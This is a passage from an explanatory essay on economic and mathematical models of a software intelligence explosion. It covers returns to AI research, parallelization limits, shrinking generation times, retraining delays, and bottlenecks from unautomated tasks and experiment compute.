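Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple economic model of this kind. It starts with AI systems that can handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. After that point, r determines whether the extra AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing the past rate of software progress with the growth in the number of human researchers. They think it is probably above 1, although Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that such estimates rest on weak data and misspecified models.

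Eth and Davidson hold computing power fixed because sceptics of an intelligence explosion usually doubt that AI systems could design and manufacture better chips fast enough. If progress can accelerate on existing chips, an explosion could happen before better ones are made. Eth and Davidson think the first systems to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better systems within months.

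Assuming fixed chips is cautious in that it leaves out growth in computing power, which Forethought expects to continue and to add to progress. But the assumption could also overstate progress, because the past data come from years when researchers had more and more chips for experiments, and the same returns may not be available without them. Eth and Davidson list this among the main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, but think there are plausible ways round it.

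### More researchers or better ones?

Ord points out that such models describe more AI labour, not greater intelligence. This applies to L = C × A: after ten doublings there are about a thousand times as many AI researchers, each as intelligent as the first.

This may not be the lower bound he takes it to be, because the model may overrate what extra labour can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the standard model, oddly, implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. If no such number exists, a thousandfold increase in workers of fixed ability is worth much less than the equation implies. The paper therefore separates capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (research output per unit of computing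 on those tasks). Only gains in efficiency act like growth in the number of researchers.

Treating the duplication exponent λ as constant raises a similar problem. If λ is always 0.5, doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by 41%, whether the increase is from one hundred to two hundred or from one million to two million. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible for very large numbers. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test changes over several rounds. AI research has sequential steps too. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers are only useful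 if they can avoid repeating each other's work and can combine their results.

Trammell adds a second limit to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as software for coordinating a team of AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, then determines effective research input.

In the case with β = 0.4, the next doubling needs 1.74 times as much research input. The software supplies twice as many researchers, but if coordination has improved so little that only 1.5 times as many can contribute, the loop slows down even though r is 1.25. If coordination improves as fast as the workforce grows, the loop speeds up, as it ordinarily does when r is above 1. Trammell finds that a moderate lag in coordination slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

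A low r is therefore more conclusive than a high one. If software has improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, a loop on fixed inputs won't explode in Trammell's model either. If it has improved faster, the outcome also depends on how well AI research can use very large teams, which hardly anyone has tried to measure. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with identical knowledge and read each other's code and experiment logs. That could bring a large one-time gain, but it wouldn't remove the limit. Identical copies also share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

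### Adding up the feedback paths

The equation with λ and β includes two effects, and a real research process has many more. Cunningham and colleagues draw the process as a network of arrows, each with its own elasticity for the two quantities it connects. To find the effect of A on its own rate of improvement, they multiply the elasticities along each path from A to dA/dt, then add the products.

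Their baseline model has two feedback paths from A to dA/dt. The first is direct and captures how existing discoveries make the next ones harder or easier. The second runs through AI capability, because more capable systems do more of the research. The elasticities of the two paths add up to the total elasticity, which separates the same three regimes as p, with the threshold at 1.

The automated Jones model fits this scheme. Its direct path has elasticity 1 − β. Its other path runs through AI labour and has elasticity 1 × λ, since 1% better software supplies 1% more labour. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the paths contribute 0.4 and 0.5, for a total of 0.9. The loop accelerates if the total exceeds 1, even if neither path does so alone. Because the elasticities along a path multiply, a low elasticity at any step reduces the whole path's contribution.

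In practice, 1% better software may raise research effort by more or less than 1%. Call this response m. The total elasticity is then 1 − β + λm, which exceeds 1 when λm exceeds β, or equivalently when (λ/β) × m exceeds 1. The last expression is the loop strength, the returns to research multiplied by the response of research effort to better software. Cunningham and colleagues split the response into two parts, which makes three terms to measure:

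loop strength = (returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency)

The first term is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, as in the derivation of r. Research effort includes human staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. To combine them, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending, assuming that a company that spends its money well pays for each input in proportion to what it contributes. If staff costs are 40% of spending and the number of staff grows by 10%, research effort grows by about 4% as a result. The method only works while progress is steady, and they don't expect it to hold if the loop pushes progress off its past trend.

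The second term is the hardest to measure, because it depends on how much more research gets done with a better model. A company could test this directly by timing complete research projects with an old model and a new one. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an indirect method, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the value of a more capable model relative to running more copies. AI companies have published almost nothing on that share. In a METR note about the paper, two of the economists call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

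For the third term, Cunningham and colleagues use studies of how capability rises with training compute. The results also apply to software efficiency if doubling it has the same effect as doubling training compute. They consider this term the best measured, but there is evidence that new methods work better on large models than on small ones, in which case the two effects are not equal.

The loop can change regime while the returns to research stay the same. In the case with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is 1.25. Suppose running AI researchers accounts for 30% of research spending and people or other inputs account for the rest, so that 1% better software raises research effort by about 0.3%, a response of 0.3. Loop strength is then 1.25 × 0.3 = 0.375, and p is 0.75. If the response rises to 0.8, loop strength reaches 1 and the sub-exponential phase ends. In the case with β = 0.6, even a response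 of 1 leaves loop strength at 0.83. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues from September 2026 puts loop strength below 1, though it seems to be rising.

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose AI systems are good at speeding up the low-level code that runs on chips, but this code already runs at half the speed the hardware allows. They can at most double its speed before this source of progress runs out. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and think AI systems are most likely to cause them where it is easy to check whether a change has worked.

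Software efficiency may also accelerate without a matching acceleration in broader skills. The loop requires only the narrow skills that improve algorithms. The broader skills that matter for most of the economy could gain less and less from better algorithms, perhaps because the relevant training data are scarce. If these gains shrink quickly enough, broad capability grows no faster than before, even as efficiency accelerates.

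### Full automation is not enough

Full automation of AI research is neither sufficient nor necessary for the loop to speed up, though Good and some other writers treat it as the point where runaway growth begins. In the model, full automation with fixed chips means L = C × A, so the response of research effort to software is 1 and loop strength equals r. If r is below 1, as in the case with β = 0.6, the loop slows down even though it is fully automated. If r is 1.25, the loop speeds up once the response passes 0.8, which can happen before full automation.

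Full automation can raise the pace in any case, perhaps by a lot. Eth and Davidson argue that it would soon be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. As an illustration, if research effort rose a hundredfold at the moment of automation and λ = 0.5, progress would become ten times as fast, and a doubling that used to take 6 months would take 18 days.

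If p is 0.9, growth after the jump in effort slows by only 7% with each doubling. The first ten doublings take about 8 months, and growth takes about six years, or 33 doublings, to fall back to the old human rate, if software can improve that far. With p = 1.1 and no jump in effort, the first ten doublings take 45 months. Over a few years, a large one-time increase in effort can matter more than whether p is above or below 1. Ord similarly notes that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human progress into every year without changing the shape of the curve.

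A hundredfold increase in effort would be hard to achieve in practice, because neither the chips for experiments nor the number of people doing work that AI systems still can't do would increase a hundredfold along with the AI researchers.

### When AI revenue buys the chips

If C is otherwise fixed, a one-time purchase of extra chips speeds up every later doubling by the same factor and leaves p unchanged. But continuous growth in C or other outside inputs can offset the loop's own slowdown. If C grows at a steady rate, software efficiency settles into exponential growth at λ/(β − λ) times that rate, which is five times in the case with β = 0.6. If chips doubled every two years, efficiency would then double about every five months.

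A loop slightly below the threshold therefore greatly amplifies outside inputs, and does so more as p approaches 1. Much also depends on who pays for the chips. The chips are part of the loop if better AI earns the money that buys them. If investors or governments supply them regardless of the state of AI, they are an outside input, and progress slows when the supply stops growing.

To see what this adds, suppose that a company puts a constant share of its revenue into chips for research, and that revenue rises by v% when software efficiency rises by 1%. (Chips never wear out in this example.) Chips then grow v times as fast as efficiency in the long run, and each 1% gain in efficiency adds 1 + v% to AI labour instead of 1%. The combined loop strength is r × (1 + v). With r at 0.83:

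| Response of revenue to software efficiency (v) | Combined loop strength | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | growth slows |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | growth slows |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | growth accelerates |

So a software loop that is too weak to accelerate by itself can still do so if a 1% gain in efficiency increases revenue by only a little over 0.2%. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller condition, revenue also pays for training compute and data, which raise capability directly. If this channel were strong enough, it could produce an acceleration without better algorithms.

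*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) works out the general case, in which several research sectors benefit from each other's discoveries and an economy finances them all. They tabulate how strongly each sector or input speeds up its own growth and that of the others, then calculate the table's dominant eigenvalue. This is the factor by which the whole system amplifies growth once all these effects are included, and growth accelerates if it is above 1. Suppose, for instance, that software and hardware research each have an elasticity of 0.7 with respect to their own progress and 0.4 with respect to the other's. Either sector would slow down if the other stood still, but together they have an eigenvalue of 1.1, so both speed up.

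In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The small amount of automation outside software suggests that the threshold is easier to cross in a whole economy than inside one company's software department. Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as simple, and the six years depend on its assumptions. They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as task automation advances fast enough, but whether it will is a hard question.

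An older line of economic theory also gives production a large role. Trammell and Korinek review models of an economy where AI can do essentially all work, and find that growth rises dramatically if machines can make more machines, even if research isn't automated. Automating research speeds up this rise but may not be enough to cause it.

It is unclear how strongly revenue or output responds to better AI. Across the whole economy, Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The response is clearly stronger within the AI industry, where company revenue is growing about threefold a year. But outside investment still pays for most of what these companies spend. This investment is partly inside the loop, because better models attract more of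 it, and partly a bet on the future that investors could withdraw for reasons unrelated to AI research.

The economic loop is also slower than the software loop, because chips need factories, data centres and power supplies. Over a few months, a company mostly has to work with the chips it already owns, so a loop with r = 0.83 slows down, though it could accelerate over ten years.

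## Can each generation gain less while progress still accelerates?

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain in capability immediately speeds up research. In a real loop, AI researchers improve only when a generation is complete. Ord's version of the model includes this delay. In it, progress can accelerate even if each generation brings a smaller percentage gain than the last, but only while generations keep getting shorter.

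Let A_n be capability after n generations, and T_n the time that the nth generation takes. Capability stays at A_n until the next generation is complete, then jumps by the gain ΔA_n = A_(n+1) − A_n. Ord proves the following theorem:

A(t) has a singularity if and only if ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite.

Capability passes every finite level before some fixed date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

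The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can't exceed its starting level plus that total, however many generations there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many generations fit in before some date, and together they raise capability past every finite level.

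Ord stresses that exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A, there is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., is infinite. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, there is a singularity, even though each generation adds only 1/n to A.

But the loop without a singularity is much faster. Suppose both loops start at a capability of 1 and their first generation takes a month. After four generations, or just over two months, the capability of the loop without a singularity is a number with 620 digits. The other loop reaches its singularity after about 101 months, and halfway there its capability is only about 70. Near the singularity, its generations would have to shrink to about 10^−30 months, far less than light takes to cross an atom. So the theorem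 helps explain what drives a singularity, but it is a poor way to judge which of two real processes would be faster.

### One series at four speeds

In the earlier series 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on, the percentage gains shrink toward zero, but the absolute gains add up to infinity. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on how long each generation takes.

If every generation takes 12 months, capability grows linearly. If the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3), growth is roughly exponential, doubling about every 8 months. If each generation takes half as long as the last (12, 6, 3, 1.5), infinitely many generations fit within 24 months. If the durations halve but can never drop below one month, growth speeds up for about two years and then becomes linear again, at 12 times the original slope.

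| Capability after | 12 months each | 12/n months | Halving | Halving, with a floor of 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | no limit | 6 |
| 3 years | 4 | 11 | – | 18 |
| 5 years | 6 | 83 | – | 42 |
| 10 years | 11 | about 12,400 | – | 102 |

In the halving series, capability is 21 one minute before the singularity, and the generation that has just finished took a minute and added 5%. All later growth depends on generations that last seconds, then milliseconds, then less. A minimum generation time of one month rules out all of that later growth. The same minimum would reduce the capability that the 12/n series reaches after ten years from about 12,400 to 95.

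These cases agree with the growth equation. Capability in this series is n at the start of the nth generation, so with a generation time of 12/n, a system twice as capable finishes its generation in half the time. The growth exponent p is therefore 1. If generation time were instead proportional to 1/A^1.2, p would be 1.2, and the singularity would arrive after 67 months. The smooth equation thus describes a stepwise loop fairly well as long as its generations can keep getting shorter.

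If the gains across all generations have a finite total, shortening the generations doesn't raise the limit on capability. For example, if the percentage gain starts at 100% and halves each generation, capability stays below 4.8 times its starting level. If the generation time also halves, starting from 12 months, progress accelerates throughout, with the doubling time falling from 12 months to a little over 8. Capability still reaches the same limit, after two years.

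### Faster than exponential without a singularity

With a fixed generation time, no singularity is possible, however large the gains become. In the smooth equation dA/dt = A², with time in years, capability starts at 1 and goes to infinity after one year. In the stepwise version with one-year generations, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This growth is double-exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. Any lower limit on generation time also prevents a singularity, as does adding a fixed delay to the smooth equation between an improvement and its effect on research.

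Smooth equations rarely produce growth of this kind. The double exponential from dA/dt = A log A is one example, and there is an argument that A log A is realistic. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who suggested that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, which makes the total value for n users proportional to n log n. Ord applies the same reasoning to AI researchers, each of whom might benefit slightly from the work of all the others. He admits that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push a loop out of the narrow range that produces this growth.

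In a stepwise model, the zone of growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity is wide. Ord calls such growth the default, because it occurs whenever the gains grow faster than capability itself and generation time has a floor. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the power-law equation, this would be the start of a hyperbola. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase about 1,300-fold in the first year and never become infinite.

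### Solomonoff and Moravec

The idea that shrinking generation times could drive an explosion goes back to the 1980s. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagines machines with roughly human problem-solving ability that join the computer science community and help make computers cheaper. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the research community, measured so that the human community is 1, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price of computing buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The constant a is set so that x doubles every four years if the community stays at its human size. As computing gets cheaper, each dollar buys more AI researchers, who shorten the next doubling.

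Solomonoff calculates that c becomes infinite after roughly 4½ years if R = 1, 11 years if R = 0.1 and 21 years if R = 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold thus makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long. He warns that such infinities usually mean that the equations are breaking down, but he still thinks it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

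Ord gives a simplified version in which each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of the researchers. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then half a year, and all of them fit within 4 years. This assumes each doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took twice as much work as the last, the extra work would cancel out the extra speed, and every doubling would take 2 years. Solomonoff's equations contain the same assumption (β = 0 in Jones's model), although better chips have needed ever more research.

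In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) explores how much these assumptions can be weakened before the singularity disappears. He first supposes that each addition to knowledge W multiplies computer speed V, so that V = e^W. Human researchers working at a steady pace would then produce exponential growth in speed. If computers do the research, dW/dt = V, and W follows log(−1/t), where time t is negative and reaches zero at the singularity. The halving series above is a stepwise version of this curve, and in both, oddly, capability stays modest until the last moment.

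Moravec soon decided that V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He found that V = W produces only exponential growth, while V = W² again produces a singularity. The squared relationship could hold if knowledge increased both the power of each computer and the number of computers.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, narrows down the boundary between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that doesn't. An exponent of 1.01 still gives a singularity, but only at t = 100, compared with t = 1 for an exponent of 2. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) has no singularity, but squaring the factor 1 + log x restores it. Ord shows that almost the same boundary applies to generation times. For a singularity, the nth generation has to be quicker than the first by a factor slightly greater than n log(n) log(log(n))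 and so on, so a factor of n^1.01 is enough but a factor of n is not.

### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

For present AI systems, the obvious obstacle is that a new model must be trained before it can do any research. Eth and Davidson considered systems that speed up their own training, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, examines the idea further.

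Forethought starts from a loop that accelerates if retraining takes no time. Its central guess is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, although it could be as few as two times or more than ten. Five doublings correspond to p = 1.2. To double the pace of the whole loop, a company must also halve its training time, which it can do by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation. Doubling the pace then takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, and p falls to about 1.17. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the time to the singularity rises from 46 months to 55. Retraining makes a much bigger difference to a loop that would otherwise accelerate very fast. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

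This calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also models a sudden start, in which companies automate AI research while training still takes 100 days and software would double about every month. In this model, half of the available computing goes to research and half to continuous retraining. The table gives the number of months until software efficiency becomes infinite.

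| Doublings of efficiency that double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, and Forethought thinks the explosion is unlikely to finish in less than 10 months. A shorter explosion is much more plausible if training runs take a month or less by the time automation arrives, or if large improvements can come without retraining, such as from better tools or more efficient ways of running a model.

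All these scenarios start with p above 1, so they show that retraining needn't stop an acceleration, but not that one will occur. They also let training times shrink without limit, which neither Eth and Davidson nor Ord expects to be possible. A company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten training can't also use it to make the model more capable, so each generation gains less partly because generations are shorter.

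### What sets the floor?

A slowdown that lengthens every generation by the same percentage matters much less than one that adds a fixed amount of time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* considers the case in which a lack of human-written data makes every step 50% longer. Each step can still be shorter than the one before. In the halving series, this would move the singularity from 24 months to 36. Adding one month to every generation would instead prevent the singularity, because an infinite number of generations, each lasting more than a month, would take infinite time.

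Training slows progress by a percentage if runs can keep getting shorter, but adds a fixed delay if they can't. Better algorithms reduce the calculations a run needs, so it takes proportionately less time on the same chips, provided it can still make full use of them. If it can't, Forethought says that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more.

In March 2025, Forethought put the training time of a leading model at about 3 months and the gap between such models at one to two years. The larger part of a generation was therefore research and other work, which AI systems can speed up. Suppose a generation consists of 9 months of research followed by 3 months of training. Making the research ten times as fast cuts the generation from 12 months to 3.9, and even instant research can't cut it below 3 unless training also gets faster. (Research on the next model can continue during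 training, so the two parts overlap in practice.)

Experiments also limit the research part, since many ideas can't be tested without a training run. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* discusses a forecast that AI will speed up progress a hundredfold within a few years, even counting the time experiments take, and calls it very unlikely. If a generation takes a year, that speedup would mean designing, testing and training a new model in less than four days.

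Some parts of the loop are far slower, and others far quicker. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest circuits on chips, takes decades. Better pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months. A better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, may take seconds. But a model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will probably run out of improvements soon if the model itself never changes. The shortest loops seem to have the least room for improvement, so their speed is a poor guide to the floor for the whole process.

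### From human speed to machine speed

Ord finds a floor on generation time a particularly likely limit, and he describes how growth might then proceed. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth at their own pace. As AI systems take over more of the work, generation times fall toward machine speed and growth is faster than exponential. When generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

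How long the accelerating phase lasts depends on how quickly generations shorten. Suppose capability doubles in every generation and the generation time falls from 12 months to a floor of one month. If each generation is 30% shorter than the last, reaching the floor takes seven generations and about three years, and capability rises 128-fold. If each is only 10% shorter, it takes 24 generations and more than nine years. By then capability would have risen about 17-million-fold, so it could well reach a ceiling before generation time reaches its floor.

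The fast exponential phase requires each generation to keep multiplying capability by the same factor. Ord assumes this in his main example but says that other patterns are possible. If the factor is falling, growth starts to slow once generation time reaches its floor. In the halving series with a one-month floor, capability grows by 5.9% a month at first. The growth rate rises to 20% a month by the end of the second year, then falls, and before the end of the third year it is lower than at the start. A sub-exponential phase can therefore follow an acceleration as well as precede one, and it could not be predicted from the growth rates of the first two years.

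### How far can shorter generations compensate?

For any generation, the doubling time of capability is

doubling time = T_n / log₂(growth factor)

A generation that doubles capability in 12 months and one that adds 5.9% in a month are equally fast. If a loop starts with a doubling in 12 months and its percentage gains then shrink, it can keep its original pace only by shortening its generations, and only until generation time reaches its floor. The table shows the smallest gain that still keeps that pace at the floor, and how far the series 1, 2, 3, 4 gets before its gains fall below that minimum.

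| Shortest possible generation | Smallest gain that keeps up the original pace | Capability when the series falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19% | about 5 |
| 1 month | 5.9% | about 17 |
| 1 week | 1.3% | about 75 |
| 1 day | 0.19% | about 530 |

Each halving of the floor on generation length allows roughly one more doubling of capability before progress drops below its original pace. With a floor of 3 months, the length of a training run in Forethought's 2025 estimate, shorter generations can compensate for only a few rounds of shrinking gains in this series. A floor of one day would allow a very large increase in capability, but training, testing and deployment would have to be about 90 times as fast as a 3-month run.

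The result also depends on how quickly the gains shrink. In the series 1, 4, 9, 16, the growth factor also falls toward one, but more slowly relative to capability. With a floor of one month, this series keeps up its original pace (a fourfold increase in 12 months) until capability reaches about 280, compared with 17 for the series 1, 2, 3, 4.

Shrinking gains from one model to the next are therefore weak evidence of a slowdown unless we also know the time between models. A company that switches from yearly to monthly releases will see much smaller gains per release even if its progress hasn't slowed. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These figures would show whether generations are getting shorter and how close they are to the length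 of the training run. They couldn't establish whether growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on how the loop would behave at capability levels nobody has observed yet.

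## How do unautomated tasks and scarce inputs hold returns down?

When AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research labour. This doubling helps less if people still have to do part of the work, or if research needs inputs that better software can't supply, such as chips for experiments. How much less depends on how well plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

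The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose writing code becomes four times cheaper relative to choosing which experiments to run. If σ is 0.5, researchers use twice as much code per choice, so their spending on code halves relative to their spending on choices. If σ is 0, they use the two in fixed proportions, and extra code alone adds nothing. Inputs are called complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

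Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the usual model of automation with complementary tasks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). Production requires a range of tasks, and machines take over more of them as technology improves. The automated tasks become cheap, spending shifts to the tasks that still need people, and those tasks then limit how fast output grows. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as teaching become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

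### The ceiling that human tasks impose

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, applies this model to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Research consists of tasks numbered from 0 to 1, and r(i) is the amount of work that goes into task i. Total research output is

R = [∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

If a human staff of size L spreads its work evenly over all the tasks, R equals L. Now suppose that AI systems do a share α of the tasks, in unlimited amounts and at no cost. With σ between 0 and 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task with unlimited work adds nothing to the integral. The people all move to the remaining tasks, each of which gets L/(1−α). The integral becomes (1−α) × [L/(1−α)]^((σ−1)/σ), which gives

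R = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With 90% of tasks automated, output therefore rises by a factor of 10^(1/(1−σ)), which is 10 at σ = 0 and about 370 at σ = 0.61. The factor of 10 comes from moving all human workers to the remaining tenth of the tasks. At σ = 0.61, abundant automated work also partly substitutes for scarce human work, which multiplies output by another 37.

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum rise in output at σ = 0 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.61 |
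|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | about 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | about 130,000-fold |

Tadepalli takes a σ of 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on economy-wide data about capital and labour, and σ could be quite different in AI research. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling with 90% automation is about 760,000-fold, so high that it would hardly matter in practice. We can therefore infer very little about the possible speedup from a claim that AI can do 90% of research tasks unless we also know σ.

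When chips are limited, research slows down well before it reaches the ceiling. The next table holds automation at 90% and σ at 0.61 and varies AI labour, measured in human researchers. The last column shows how strongly research effort responds to better software, which is one of the factors in loop strength.

| AI labour relative to human staff | Research output relative to human staff alone | Extra output from 1% more AI labour |
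|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10 times | 0.90% |
| 100 times | 68 times | 0.66% |
| 1,000 times | 207 times | 0.31% |
| 10,000 times | 315 times | 0.09% |

In the earlier case with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the returns to research are 1.25, and the loop accelerates only if the response is above 0.8. With automation fixed at 90%, the response is above 0.8 only while AI labour is between 4 and 32 times the human staff. The loop would start in a sub-exponential phase, accelerate for three doublings of efficiency, and then slow because of the remaining human tasks.

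### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

In practice, automation wouldn't stay at 90%, because better AI systems can do more of the tasks. Tadepalli's model makes both efficiency and capability depend on the level of technology A. Efficiency (work per unit of computing on automated tasks) rises as A^η. As capability improves, the share of tasks that AI systems can't do shrinks as A^(−μ). Research output R replaces the number of researchers in Jones's equation:

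dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

With human staff and chips fixed, the growth rate of A keeps rising in the long run if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- λη > β (efficiency)
- λμ > (1−σ)β (capability)

The efficiency condition is the familiar requirement that research labour grow faster than ideas get harder to find. With η = 1, it reduces to λ > β. The capability condition requires the human share of the work to shrink at a minimum rate that depends on σ. With λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 and σ = 0.61, μ must be above 0.31, so each doubling of A has to remove about a fifth of the tasks that still need people. At σ = 0, each doubling has to remove 43%.

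If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, the supply of automated work keeps growing, but people can't keep up with the tasks that remain unautomated. Output can't exceed a ceiling of L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). If that ceiling rises too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of research, progress eventually slows, however much AI labour is available.

If capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, AI labour runs short. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 9,000 more. Its output can't exceed that of 10,000 researchers, even if AI systems learn to do every task, because the same chips then have to cover more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in an ordinary growth model. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers is fixed, and growth slows as it does with a fixed human staff.

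The slower of the two improvements therefore determines whether the loop accelerates in the long run. When Tadepalli fits the model to past data, efficiency is more often the obstacle, though the estimates are very uncertain. AI never automates research completely in the model, but an explosion is still possible if the human share keeps shrinking quickly enough. Aghion, Jones and Jones, by contrast, emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

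This result depends on μ staying constant. If the last few per cent of tasks are unusually hard to automate, perhaps because they involve judgement that is hard to check, μ falls and the human tasks become a lasting obstacle. The model may also be too pessimistic. It treats better work on an automated task as greater efficiency, as if one excellent choice of research direction were worth a certain number of adequate ones. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by AI systems with better research judgement than any person.

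### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing that runs the AI researchers. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and these experiments use much of an AI company's computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took only 10%. Better software can add AI researchers without adding chips, so the researchers may have to wait for their results.

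Whether this stops the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments. Suppose the two start out equally important, and AI multiplies research labour by 100 while experiments stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output only doubles, and more labour can't raise it beyond that. With an elasticity of 1, it rises 10-fold, and with an elasticity of 2, about 30-fold. At an elasticity of 1 or more, adding labour can raise output without limit.

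Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how the mix of labour and research computing responded to their relative prices. They found that the two are substitutes in their baseline specification, which uses the total amount of research computing, but complements in their "frontier experiments" specification, which also accounts for how large the leading models have become.

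The same history can support both conclusions, as an invented example shows. Suppose computing becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 30 times as much of it per researcher. The quantity has changed by more than the price, so the elasticity is about 1.5. But if the leading models have also become 100 times larger, a full-size experiment costs 10 times as much relative to wages, and each researcher can run only 0.3 times as many. Measured in experiments, the quantity has changed by less than the price, so the elasticity is about 0.5.

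The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as an experiment. The number of experiments researchers can run has grown if they can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, but it has fallen if they have to test ideas at close to the size of the latest model. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Four companies over a decade are also a small sample, and none of them increased research labour anything like a hundredfold without adding chips.

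Eth and Davidson, among others, reply that smarter researchers can manage with fewer or smaller experiments. A researcher who picks good ideas twice as often needs half as many tests to find the same number of improvements. Trammell expects AI systems to develop this kind of judgement much faster than people can. Researchers can also test an idea on several small models and extrapolate the results, or stop a failing test early.

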